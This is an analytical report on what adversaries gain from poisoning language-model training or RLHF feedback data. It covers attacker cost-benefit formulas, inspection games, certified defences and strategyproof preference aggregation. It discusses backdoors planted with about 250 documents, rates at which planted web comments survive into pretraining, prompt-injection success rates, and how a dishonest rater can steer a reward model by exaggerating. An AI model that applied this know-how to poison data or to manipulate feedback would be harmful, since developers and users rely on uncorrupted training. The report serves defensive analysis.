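# How much an adversary would gain from poisoning AI training or feedback data

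## What poisoning is and how an attacker's gain is reckoned

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to make an AI model behave as an attacker wants. Feedback poisoning does the same through the human ratings, votes or thumbs-up signals that developers use to train a model. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, dates the first known attack to 2006, when researchers fed false network traffic to a program that learned to recognise computer worms. Other researchers trained a spam filter on junk mail filled with words from legitimate messages, which made it block legitimate mail too.

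Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, have given attackers more opportunity to poison data because they learn from far more text than anyone can read, much of it written by strangers. Researchers have run many experiments on whether an attacker can change such a model. It is harder to establish whether the attacker gains more than they spend, since people who poison data do not publish their spending or gains. An estimate has to start with how poisoned data enter the training set.

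### How developers build a model, and where outsiders come in

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous collection of text, where it learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). They then fine-tune it on much smaller sets of examples that show it how to answer questions and behave as an assistant. Part of this later training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. First, developers train a model that can follow a user's question. Next, they collect preference labels, which record which of two answers a rater judged better, and train a reward model on those labels to score answers. Finally, they have the main model generate answers and adjust it towards the ones that score highly. RLHF once stood for nearly all of this later training, but Lambert now describes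 it as one part, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a developer can verify, where a rater's taste can have much less influence.

Material from outsiders reaches every one of these stages. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected from community and other sites, conversations of ChatGPT and Codex users who have not opted out, and work by vendors and hired professionals. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl, datasets from the code and model-sharing platforms GitHub and HuggingFace, and preference data for reinforcement learning. Anthropic may also train on chats that users submit through its thumbs and feedback buttons. Both companies filter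 what they collect, and neither discloses how much weight a single page or thumbs-up carries.

Preference labels deserve a closer look, because a rater who lies is attacking a formula. Most reward models rest on one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In the notation of *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), it is:

P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The chance that a rater prefers one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the gap is 0, 73% when the gap is 1 and 88% when the gap is 2. Training sets the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

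A false label enters this calculation the same way as an honest one, but it can have a larger effect. Suppose the reward model already favours an answer by 2 points. One more honest label widens the gap with a force of 0.12 (1 − 0.88), while a label that contradicts it pushes back with a force of 0.88, about seven times as much. Honest labels on similar answers then pull the score back, so one dishonest rater's influence depends heavily on how many other people rated comparable material.

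### What attackers try to do to a model

Some attackers poison data to make a model worse at everything or useless on some subject. NIST calls this availability poisoning. Developers who track ordinary performance scores will usually notice the drop. The poison may also fail to survive data preparation. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) put several kinds of planted text through automatic rewriting of the kind some developers apply to training data. The rewriting removed the signal from text meant to make a model produce nonsense, but about two-thirds of planted factual claims kept their meaning.

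Those planted claims serve a different aim, steering. The attacker wants the model to favour a product, a party or a version of events, but otherwise to work normally. Graf and colleagues tested steering with pairs of rivals such as Boeing and Airbus.

A backdoor is behaviour that a poisoned model shows only when a chosen trigger appears in its input. For example, a rare phrase might make the model drop its safety rules. Backdoors have attracted much of the recent alarm about poisoning, partly because Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough to plant one across the model sizes they tested. But the attacker gains nothing from a backdoor until somebody supplies the trigger, so the attacker must either be able to reach the system at the right moment or use a trigger that ordinary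 users type.

The categories of poisoning attack overlap. If a model produces gibberish whenever a user names a certain company, it is degraded on one topic, but the company's name also works as a trigger. Fendley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, point out that the older split between targeted and untargeted attacks, which researchers devised for programs that sort inputs into classes, does not cover every case when a model writes text. An attacker's gain depends less on the category of attack than on whose decisions it changes and when.

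People often confuse poisoning with retrieval manipulation, in which an attacker plants content for an AI system to look up while it answers. Retrieval manipulation doesn't change the trained model. NIST distinguishes the two by what the attacker controls, which is training data in poisoning and the documents or web pages that a system reads at runtime in retrieval manipulation. An attacker can use one web page for both, but the timing differs. A planted page can affect answers as soon as a system finds it, and its effect ends when it disappears or drops out of the search results. Poisoned data has no effect until a model is trained on it. OpenAI's crawl for GPT-5.5 ended in about December 2025, roughly four months before the model reached the European market on 23 April 2026. Anthropic was still crawling for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the month of its release.

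### The calculation

An attacker's expected net gain is

G = pV − C − qL

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V is what success is worth to the attacker, C is the cost, q is the chance of being caught and L is the penalty. The penalty covers more than fines: a seller may lose a shop account, and a rater may lose the job. The formula assumes an attacker who cares only about the average outcome. Someone who dreads prison more than the arithmetic suggests should enter a larger L.

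It helps to break p into three chances that multiply:

p = p(in) × p(learn) × p(last)

For an attack to succeed, the poisoned data must get into the training set, the model must learn the intended behaviour from them, and the effect must last until someone uses the model in a way that matters to the attacker. If the chances of these steps are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the overall chance of success, p, is 0.1, much lower than the chance of any single step.

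Graf and colleagues roughly estimated each step for comments on web pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%. They then simulated the attack by replacing existing comments with planted text, without touching live sites. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of one openly documented data pipeline. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13% per page.

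The 0.13% chance per page should not be used as p(in) in the formula, because an attacker can try many pages. At that rate, getting 250 documents in would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. The attacker would need fewer attempts than this, because most of those pages have no comment section and can be skipped. Using only the extraction and filtering figures, about 6,300 posted comments would be enough. A low chance per page therefore mainly raises C, because the attacker has to post more comments, and p(in) may still be high. However, a single new filter could remove every copy at once, and sites may have protections against automated posting that a scan of stored pages cannot detect.

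In the same experiments, the attacker had less success in getting models to learn the planted preference and keep it. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) favoured the planted brand in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data then cut that 19-point shift to 2.6 points. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of its shift. If larger models continued to keep less, commercial models would keep very little, but they are so much larger than the models tested that this is a guess. Backdoors may last longer, as NIST cites work in which they survived further safety training.

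A shift of 2.6 points is a weak success. An estimate can account for the shortfall by lowering p, or by lowering V to reflect fewer changed decisions, but doing both would count the shortfall twice.

The value also splits into three:

V = value per affected decision × affected decisions per month × months

If a seller earns $20 on each purchase that a poisoned recommendation wins, and wins 100 purchases a month for a year, V is $24,000. The duration is hard to estimate. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and a new leading model, Opus 5.5, in September, so poison in Opus 5 would have been in the leading model for only about two months. But planted pages can outlast any one model. OpenAI's crawled data for GPT-5.5 go back to about 2018, so a page collected for one training run may be used again in the next.

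### The break-even value

Usually nobody outside knows V. The way round this is to set G to zero and solve for it. From pV = C + qL it follows that

V* = (C + qL)/p

V* is the break-even value, the least that success must be worth for the attack to cover its expected costs. Suppose an attack costs $1,000, carries a 10% chance of a $40,000 penalty (so qL = $4,000) and succeeds one time in ten. Then V* = $5,000/0.1 = $50,000. The seller with $24,000 at stake would lose $2,600 on average by attacking. If each changed purchase is worth $20, the seller would need to change 2,500 purchases to break even.

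In the example, halving the cost to $500 lowers V* only to $45,000, because the expected penalty makes up four-fifths of the attacker's original total expected cost. Halving the chance of success doubles V* to $100,000. A cheap attack with poor odds can therefore be worse for the attacker than an expensive one with good odds. Headlines about attacks that cost a few dollars tend to omit this point.

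Outsiders can estimate V* because they can measure or look up most of its parts. Researchers can run an attack on their own models to find p and record what they spend to find C. V is harder to find because it appears only in the attacker's private accounts or, if the motive is political, exists only in the attacker's mind. Once V* is known, anyone can compare it with public figures such as a firm's profit margin or advertising budget. If success would have to be worth more than the whole market for a product, sellers of that product are unlikely to attempt the attack.

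The estimates of q and L are the least reliable inputs. Enforcement records contain only the attackers who were caught, so any estimate of q leaves out the undetected ones. V* is still at least C/p, its value when there is no penalty, which is $10,000 in the example. In practice, V* is often a wide range.

### The attacker's next-best method

Even when G is positive, poisoning is worthwhile only if it gains the attacker more than the best other use of the money, such as advertising, search manipulation or a bribe. Suppose the seller could instead buy $3,000 of advertising, with no penalty and an 8% chance of the same success. Advertising breaks even at a V of $37,500. Poisoning beats it only if the extra 2 percentage points of success cover the extra $2,000 of cost and risk, which requires a V above $100,000, twice the threshold for poisoning considered alone. If V is between $37,500 and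 $100,000, the attacker gains more by advertising.

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists older ways of manipulating shared information: ideological editing of Wikipedia, link farms, and coordinated posting on forums. Somebody who already does these things to influence human readers may reach a training set at almost no extra cost. For them, only the extra cost and risk count toward C and qL, so V* can fall close to zero. This is probably the easiest route to a profitable attack, and the attacker needs no special interest in AI.

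The difficulty of alternatives to poisoning also changes. Anthropic (2026) reports that hidden instructions in emails and web pages, a hostile form of retrieval manipulation, worked within 15 attempts 83.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5. When a developer blocks one method of attack, the others become more attractive by comparison.

### Who the attackers are

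Attackers differ most in what they put into V.

| Attacker | What success is worth | Likely next-best method |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Profit on purchases that the model's recommendations win | Advertising, search manipulation |
| Propagandist | People who meet a claim and believe or repeat it | Paid posts, planted news stories |
| Spammer | Clicks and sign-ups, worth little each but numerous | Search spam, bulk email |
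| Protester | Publicity, or trouble for a company that uses their work | Lawsuits, public campaigns |
| Dishonest rater | Pay for effort not made, or a model that shares the rater's views | Honest work, or another job |
| Insider | Revenge, or a bribe | Leaks, theft, ordinary sabotage |
| State | A rival's unreliable systems, or a backdoor to use in a crisis | Espionage, hacking, broadcasting |

How much an attacker values success tends to go with its aim. In recommender systems, the programs that suggest products or films, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) attributes attacks on overall quality mostly to competing platforms, and the promotion or demotion of particular items to individual vendors. A spammer needs to influence many small decisions, so a model with few users is worthless as a target. A state might care about a single decision.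 Protesters often have no money at stake, in which case V* is the amount they would have to be willing to pay for the result. Artists who use Nightshade, a tool that alters their pictures to spoil them as training data, mainly want companies to stop taking the pictures.

Insiders are the most likely to get poisoned data in, since they already work on the pipeline. They also face a large L, and a high q if few colleagues had the same access. The types of attacker can also overlap. Hershkovitz describes states that hire criminals for deniability and rivals that recruit insiders.

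Hershkovitz's memorandum describes attackers' motives fairly well but is a poor guide to how often anyone acts on them. He calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", yet later says that attacks on the training stages of deployed language models remain largely theoretical, though people have tried to manipulate deployed systems in other ways. He also reports that criminal groups now sell poisoning as a service. A market price would give a better estimate of C than any laboratory work, but he quotes none, and his only reference whose title names such a service is an article on a website called AI Competence.

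## Game theory: when attacking pays and how much damage is possible

The formula for expected net gain treats the attacker's chances of succeeding and of being caught as fixed, but the developer partly controls both by deciding how much data to check and how to train on it. The amount of checking worth paying for depends on how many people attack, and more people attack when there is less checking. Game theory looks for choices that make sense for each side given what the other side does.

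### Spam filters and the order of moves

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a filter's owner and a spammer. The spammer's payoff is the value of the messages that get through minus the cost of disguising them. The owner gains a point for each correct decision, loses a point for letting spam through, and loses 10 or more for blocking a legitimate message. The owner moves first by training an ordinary filter. The spammer, who knows exactly how the filter works, then finds the lowest-cost changes that would get each message past it, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. Finally, the owner rebuilds the filter to account for those changes.

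In Dalvi and colleagues' experiment, the spammer gained 20 points for each delivered message and lost 1 point for each added word. The ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The filter rebuilt in response missed 93. The attack therefore got 387 more messages through while the filter stayed the same, but no extra messages once it was rebuilt. An estimate of an attacker's gain against a fixed defence applies only until the defender reacts. When the two sides kept playing in a simplified version of the game, play never settled. Words that spammers added to look innocent became signs of spam, so spammers dropped them, and the words then looked innocent again.

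Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, used a leader-follower game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other sees it before responding. The email provider leads by choosing a filter, and the sender follows by altering messages. Slightly simplified, each side tries to keep its own total cost low:

provider's cost = Σ aᵢ · loss(f(x′ᵢ), yᵢ) + (ρ/2)‖w‖²

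sender's cost = Σ bᵢ · loss*(f(x′ᵢ), yᵢ) + (λ/2n) Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is one of n original messages, x′ᵢ is its altered version, yᵢ is its label (spam or not), and f is the filter's score. The weights aᵢ and bᵢ are how much each message matters to each side. The provider's second term penalizes an overcomplicated filter, where w is the filter's settings, and the sender's second term penalizes altering messages. To solve the game, the provider predicts the sender's best response to every possible filter, then chooses the filter that does best after that response.

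A sender wants messages delivered and gains nothing from the provider's losses as such, so the two costs are not opposites. In tests on four collections of email, a filter designed against a sender who wants delivery significantly outperformed one designed against a purely destructive sender in 48 comparisons and did worse in 9. Brückner and Scheffer also varied λ, the penalty for altering messages. When they raised it 256-fold, the number of words the sender in their model added to each spam message fell from 14.6 to 0.8. That is a prediction about an ideal sender, and nobody checked it against real spammers.

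Neither model covers poisoning. Dalvi and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody has tampered with the training data, and Brückner and Scheffer's sender acts only after training. A poisoner has to act before training, usually without knowing what the finished model will be like. The developer acts both before and after the poisoner, first choosing what data to collect and filter, then testing the trained model and perhaps discarding it. Being able to test and discard the model gives the developer a large advantage, but only if the tests detect the poisoning.

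### An inspection game

Suppose an outsider supplies a batch of data and the developer inspects some share s of all batches. An inspection always finds the poison, which both stops the attack and exposes the attacker. An attacker who escapes inspection expects pV − C, where p is now the chance of success without an inspection. One who is inspected loses C + L. The expected gain is therefore

G = (1 − s)pV − C − sL

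An attacker is indifferent between attacking and staying away when G is zero, which happens at

s* = (pV − C)/(pV + L)

With pV = $10,000, C = $1,000 and L = $20,000, the break-even inspection rate s* is 9,000/30,000, or 30%. If the developer inspects more often than that, attacking loses money on average. If inspections exposed attackers only after they had collected their gains, the required rate would be (pV − C)/L, or 45%. Inspections that stop the attack as well as lead to punishment can therefore be a third less frequent.

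| Change from the starting case | Inspection rate needed |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| No penalty (L = $0) | 90% |
| Penalty doubles to $40,000 | 18% |
| Attack cost rises to $5,000 | 16.7% |
| Expected value halves to $5,000 | 16% |
| Expected value rises to $100,000 | 82.5% |

Adding $1,000 to the attacker's cost lowers the required inspection rate by 3.3 points, while adding $1,000 to the penalty lowers it by only 1 point, because the attacker always pays the cost but pays the penalty only when inspected. High-value attackers are hard to deter by inspection alone, because the required rate approaches 100% as pV grows, whatever the penalty.

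Inspecting must also be worthwhile for the developer. Suppose an inspection costs $600 and stopping a poisoned batch saves $30,000. Inspecting then pays only if more than 2% of batches are poisoned. If both sides choose at the same time, the only stable outcome is that the developer inspects 30% of batches and attackers poison 2%. In this version of the game, raising the penalty makes the developer inspect less, but attackers still poison 2% of batches because that figure depends on the developer's costs.

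The developer does much better by moving first and publicly committing to an inspection rate. In the simultaneous game, inspections and damage together cost $600 per batch on average. A developer who commits to inspecting slightly more than 30% of batches spends about $180 per batch, and attackers with these payoffs stay away. But the commitment has to be believable, because once the attacks stop, the developer will be tempted to skip inspections and save the $180.

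### Attackers who choose their method

Khodabakhsh and Akhtar (2021), in *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection Against Rational Attackers*, studied people who try to fool face-recognition cameras or pass off faked video as real. With d for the chance of detection, their attacker's payoff is

u = r(1 − d) − c_f · d − c

where r is the reward for success, c_f the cost of failure and c the cost of the attack. Setting u to zero gives d = (r − c)/(r + c_f). This is the inspection rate again, with r in place of pV and c_f in place of L.

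Their attacker also picks whichever method has the highest payoff, which makes average detection rates misleading. Suppose a detector catches two kinds of attack 95% of the time and a third kind 20% of the time. Its average is 70%, far above the 30% needed to deter an attack in the inspection game. But an attacker who uses the third kind expects to gain 0.8 × $10,000 − 0.2 × $20,000 − $1,000 = $3,000. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar therefore judge a detector by its worst result. To guess how it would handle a new method, they leave one known method out of training and measure how often the detector catches it. They repeat this for every method and take the lowest rate.

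Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, looked at the same kind of contest from both sides. Their subject is adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a finished image classifier give the wrong answer. Attacking pays if the attack success rate is above

(O + R₋)/(R₊ + R₋)

where O is the cost per attempt, R₊ the reward for success and R₋ the loss from failure. With the dollar figures used above, the threshold is 21,000/30,000, or 70%, the mirror image of a 30% inspection rate. Samsinger and colleagues think that the real threshold is close to zero, because authorities rarely punish such attacks and the rewards are much larger than the costs. If so, a rational attacker attacks whenever there is any chance of success. This seems less convincing for poisoning, where the attacker may need thousands of posts or a job on the data team.

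On the defender's side, they start from the fact that the defences they reviewed make a classifier worse on ordinary images. A defence isn't worth using if the share of inputs that the attacker can alter is at or below

Δacc/(Δacc + Δrob)

where Δacc is the accuracy that the defence loses on ordinary inputs and Δrob is the accuracy that it gains on attacked ones. A defence that loses 8 points and gains 40 breaks even when attackers control 8/48, or about 17%, of inputs. For the published defences that Samsinger and colleagues examined, the thresholds were about 17% and 10%. They suspect that the real share of altered inputs is often far lower, perhaps 1%, in which case the owner should leave the classifier undefended even though attackers will attack.

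The rule treats every mistake as equally harmful. If a mistake on an attacked input does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share in the example falls from 17% to 2%. Someone who attacks a bank or a hospital will aim for the most harmful mistakes, so the rule probably understates the value of defences.

Both 2021 papers study attacks on finished classifiers, and only part of their reasoning applies to poisoning. The payoff formula still applies, with the chance of detection now covering filters, tests and later investigations. The warning about averages also applies, since a poisoner can choose between web pages, feedback buttons and a contractor's account, and will choose the least protected. Defences against poisoning have a similar drawback, because filters discard good data along with bad. But the 17% threshold doesn't apply to training data, because it refers to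 inputs that an attacker alters while a classifier is in use, each of which affects one decision. A poisoned training example can affect millions of later answers, and in Graf and colleagues' experiments, poisoning a far smaller share of the training data was enough to shift a model's brand preference.

A poisoner also faces different risks from someone attacking a finished classifier, who can often see at once whether an input worked and try again. The poisoner may have to wait months for the model to learn whether the attack worked, and will have spent most of the money by then.

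### Spreading effort over time

Some systems learn continuously from arriving data, which lets an attacker watch the results and adjust. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, modelled this case. At each step t a new data point zₜ arrives, the attacker may change it to aₜ, and the model θₜ learns from the changed version. The attacker wants to keep the running total of this cost low:

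gₜ = λ · (how far θₜ is from what the attacker wants) + (how much the attacker changed zₜ)

The weight λ is how much the attacker values the effect compared with the effort. An attacker with a small λ changes little or nothing. Later costs count slightly less than earlier ones.

In a simple test, a model had to learn the centres of two groups of numbers, which were −1 and +1. The attacker tried to make it learn −3 and +3 instead. Over 500 steps, an attacker who did nothing had a total loss of 3,643, because the model drifted to the true centres. An attacker who minimised the loss at each step separately did hardly better, at 3,372, because making any single small change larger never seemed worthwhile. An attacker who planned ahead cut the total to 1,265. Knowing all the future data in advance would have cut it only to 1,256, so the attacker's ignorance of future data gave the model almost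 no protection.

The planner changed the data heavily at first, then made small changes to hold the model in place. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern with real datasets. In several of those tests, the planner's total cost after about 50 steps was higher than it would have been without an attack, and the attack became worthwhile only later. If the developer catches an attacker early, the attacker has therefore incurred most of C and gained little of V, so early detection is worth more than the same detection rate spread evenly over time.

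Zhang and colleagues chose the units and λ, so the totals can be used to compare plans but can't be converted into dollars. Their attacker also sees the model after every step and can alter every data point. An attacker targeting a large language model that is retrained every few months sees the updated model far less often and supplies only a small fraction of the data.

### Where the game models are weakest

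All of these models depend on how much an attack is worth to the attacker, which the developer seldom knows. Suppose the developer inspects 30% of batches because it estimates pV at $10,000, but pV is $100,000 for one attacker. That attacker expects to gain 0.7 × $100,000 − $1,000 − 0.3 × $20,000 = $63,000. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's payoffs, but concede that in practice each could only make a rough guess.

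Attackers may also misjudge their prospects. In the inspection game, nobody attacks at an inspection rate of 35%, but an attacker who believes the rate is 10% will attack anyway and lose money on average. Others may not care about the money. Samsinger and colleagues put little weight on the outcomes in which both sides mix their choices, because a small change by one side pushes the other to an extreme. The 30% figure is therefore more useful as a threshold than as a forecast of behavior.

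Another simplification is to assume a single attacker. Brückner and Scheffer merge all email senders, honest and dishonest, into one player. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar show how to sort attackers by budget and weight each group by its size, but they lack the statistics to do this, so they treat all attackers as one group. Merging matters because each attacker is deterred, or not, individually. If a hundred sellers each have a pV of $5,000 and another has a pV of $100,000, an inspection rate of 30% deters the hundred but not the one who can gain most. Attackers can also interfere with each other. If two rivals each plant praise for their own product, the effects may cancel out, in which case both have overestimated p. People who supply ratings can also misreport for their own reasons, which calls for a different kind of model.

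### Certified bounds

A developer who cannot guess the attacker's motives can instead use a certified bound, which is a proven limit on the harm any attacker could do with a given amount of poisoned data. The bound holds whether or not the attacker is rational.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, let the attacker see all the clean training data and the developer's method before adding poisoned points. The developer then removes outliers, which are points far from the typical example of their class, and trains on the rest. The attacker wants the model to make as many mistakes as possible. Their bound is approximately

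worst-case loss ≤ min over θ of [average loss on clean data + ε × largest loss on any permitted point]

Here θ is a possible model, loss measures how badly the model fits, and ε is the ratio of poisoned points to clean ones. A permitted point is one that survives outlier removal. The bound is low if some model fits the clean data well and doesn't fit any permitted point very badly. To compute the bound, Steinhardt and colleagues repeatedly find the worst permitted point for the current model and adjust the model to fit that point better. Together these points form an actual attack, so the method both bounds the damage and shows how close a real attack comes to that bound.

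"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" tested its method on two small image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish. Even with poisoned points equal to 30% of the clean data, it certified error rates of at most 7% and 10%, and no attack tested pushed the error above 4%. Film reviews were much easier to attack. With 3% poisoned data, the error in classifying reviews as positive or negative rose from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain nearly 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to the verdict, so an attacker has many ways to build harmful examples that do not look like outliers.

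The good results for images depend on a filter fitted to clean data. When Steinhardt and colleagues fitted the filter to the poisoned data instead, as a real developer would have to, the attacker could shift what it accepted as normal. With 30% poison, the error on handwritten digits then rose from 1% to 40%, although the task was still safe at 5% or less. The proof also requires a convex loss, meaning that training can't get stuck at a poor solution, and neural networks don't meet this condition. Steinhardt and colleagues offer the bounds as a tool for comparing defences at the design stage, since computing them requires clean data that a developer of a live system would not have.

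*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) avoids the convexity requirement. The developer splits the training data into many separate parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on each example's content, and trains one sub-model on each part. The sub-models vote on every answer. An inserted example falls into only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose 700 sub-models vote for one answer and 200 for the next most popular. Each inserted example can move at most one vote from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the gap of 500 by two. After 249 insertions the leader still wins by 451 to 449, so an attacker needs at least 250, enough to force a tie, to change the result. The proof holds for any kind of sub-model and any content the attacker writes.

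The guarantee is much weaker on harder tasks. For at least half of the test images, Levine and Feizi could certify the answer against more than 500 inserted images for reading handwritten digits, but against only nine for recognising objects in small colour photographs. On harder tasks, sub-models trained on little data make more mistakes and agree less often, so the winning answer leads by fewer votes.

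No one seems to have published a guarantee of this kind for a commercial language model, perhaps because the method would be impractical at that scale. Certifying an answer against the 250 documents that Souly, Rando and colleagues needed for a backdoor requires the leading answer to be more than 500 votes ahead, which takes at least 501 sub-models even if they all agree. Splitting 10 trillion training tokens among them leaves about 20 billion each. By a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about a billion parameters, far too small to compete with current products. All 501 models would also have to process every question. Voting also works best when there are few possible answers, and two language models rarely write the same paragraph.

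Voting may work better than the guarantee implies, because the guarantee assumes that a single document can corrupt a sub-model. If each sub-model also took about 250 documents to corrupt, overturning the 700 to 200 vote would require around 62,500 documents, placed in the right parts of the data. But the 250-document figure comes from experiments with particular attacks, and a cleverer attacker might need fewer.

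### Damage to the model and gain to the attacker

Limiting the damage poisoning can do to a model doesn't necessarily limit what the attacker gains. Suppose a lender knows that poisoning can raise its model's error rate by at most 6 percentage points, or 600 extra mistakes in 10,000 loan decisions. If each mistake is worth $50 to a fraudster, the most the fraudster can gain is $30,000. But someone who wants the model to wrongly approve a $1 million loan needs only one mistake, which the bound allows. Bounding the gain therefore also requires a limit on what any one decision is worth to the attacker, which again depends on the unknown V. Large damage can also be worth nothing to an attacker. The attack on film reviews nearly doubled the error rate, but it is hard to think of anyone who would pay for that, except perhaps a competitor.

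Guarantees about individual answers are more useful for pricing an attack, because they set a minimum cost. If a model's answer to a question is guaranteed not to change with fewer than 250 inserted documents, an attacker who wants to change it has to get at least 250 into the training set. At the survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured, the attacker would have to post about 6,300 comments, which would cost $630 at 10 cents each. That cost would deter a spammer who expects to make $100 from the answer, but is unlikely to deter a company with millions of dollars in sales at stake.

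## Theory of raters who misreport to steer a model

Some raters who supply preference labels care how the finished model behaves. A rater who wants a model to favour a political party or an employer's product may get closer to that by exaggerating than by labelling honestly. Researchers in mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules for people who may lie, study how much such a rater can gain by lying and whether combining labels differently would remove that gain.

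### The gain from misreporting

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare two models, one trained on a rater's false labels and one trained on the same rater's honest labels:

gainᵢ = Jᵢ(model from false labels) − Jᵢ(model from honest labels)

Jᵢ is the value of a model to rater i, judged by i's true preferences. The rater's gain from misreporting is the increase in Jᵢ when i lies instead of labeling truthfully, while everyone else's labels stay the same. A training method is strategyproof if this gain is never above zero, whatever lie the rater tells and whatever the others report. It is ε-strategyproof if the gain never exceeds ε.

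The gain from misreporting replaces pV in the formula for expected net gain, so lying pays only if the gain exceeds C + qL. Suppose a model that follows a rater's wishes completely is worth $10,000 more to that rater than one that ignores them, and ε is 1% of that range. The rater can then gain at most $100, so a 2% chance of losing a $6,000 contract (qL = $120) makes lying unprofitable. For a rater with $1 million at stake, the cap is $10,000, and the same risk is too small to deter lying.

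### Averages and medians

Suppose five raters want a model's formality to be 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each is happier the closer the result is to their own number. If the developer averages honest reports, the result is 5. The rater who wants 8 can report 10 instead, which raises the average to 5.4. Without the limit of 10, this rater could report 23 and get exactly 8.

If the developer takes the median instead, the result is 5 even if the last rater reports 10. Any report of 5 or more gives the same result, and a lower report moves it away from 8.

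Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that strategyproof rules share a structure. Each rater in effect faces a menu of possible results that depends only on the other raters' reports, and an honest report always selects the result the rater likes best. If the other reports are 2, 4, 5 and 6, the median can be anywhere from 4 to 5, and a rater who honestly reports 8 gets 5, the closest available result to 8. Under averaging, the menu runs from 3.4 to 5.4, but an honest 8 gives only 5, so the rater can get a better result by exaggerating.

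Lies can also cancel out. If all five raters exaggerate under averaging, they settle on reports of 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, and the average is 5 again. This result depends on the symmetry of the example, but it shows why a calculation with one liar can overstate the gain from lying when other raters lie too.

Using the median also assumes one report per person. If the rater who wants 8 opens two more accounts and reports 8 from each, the seven reports have a median of 6. Three of the five raters could also control the result if they agreed to lie.

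### What one dishonest rater can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues study several raters who each label a fixed set of comparisons. They describe every answer by a list of features, and a rater's value for an answer is a weighted sum of those features. The methods they criticise estimate each rater's weights and then look for a good compromise.

In one of their examples, with names added to the features, rater 1 cares only about brevity and rater 2 only about politeness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on politeness. A is worth 1 in total and B only 0.75, so a developer who maximises the total picks A. If rater 1 pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like brevity, A appears to be worth 0 to rater 1 and 0.5 in total. B still totals 0.75, so the developer picks B. Rater 1 gains 0.25 and rater 2 loses 0.5.

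The same paper also shows that one strategic rater can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad. Suppose 100 honest raters each value answer A at almost 1, and one dishonest rater values it at 0. Answer B is worth 0.01 to the dishonest rater and nothing to anyone else, but it scores very highly on a feature that nobody cares about. The dishonest rater claims to care about that feature 100 times as strongly as any honest rater cares about anything. This is just enough to make B win, and the total value falls from almost 100 to 0.01.

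The dishonest rater gains only 0.01, although the harm to everyone else is larger, so even a small effort or risk would remove the reason to lie. The example also assumes that the developer lets one person's claimed intensity outweigh a hundred others. In the Bradley–Terry formula, raters with more intense preferences label more consistently, so the liar would label almost without wavering, and a developer could cap the strength of any one rater's estimated tastes. The example is good evidence that adding up estimated tastes is fragile, but it gives little reason to think raters have much to gain from lying.

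### Why strategyproof training can be k times worse

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, a developer who switches to any strategyproof method can get bad results. With k raters, any such method will in some cases achieve only about 1/k of the value of the best policy (the rule by which a model chooses its answers).

Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, if at least three candidates can win an election, the only voting rule under which no voter ever gains by lying is a dictatorship, which always follows one fixed voter. Kleine Buening and colleagues turn an election into a training problem with one prompt and one possible answer per candidate. Each rater values their favourite answer at 1, their next choice at slightly less than 1, and everything else at close to 0. If a strategyproof training method did well on all such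 problems, it would give a voting rule that the theorem rules out. So a strategyproof method has to always follow one fixed rater or choose only between two fixed answers, both of which may be nearly worthless.

With five raters, suppose the dictator's favourite is X and everyone else ranks X last. The other four value answer Y at 1, and the dictator values it at 0.99. Y is worth 4.99 in total, but the method picks X, which is worth 1.

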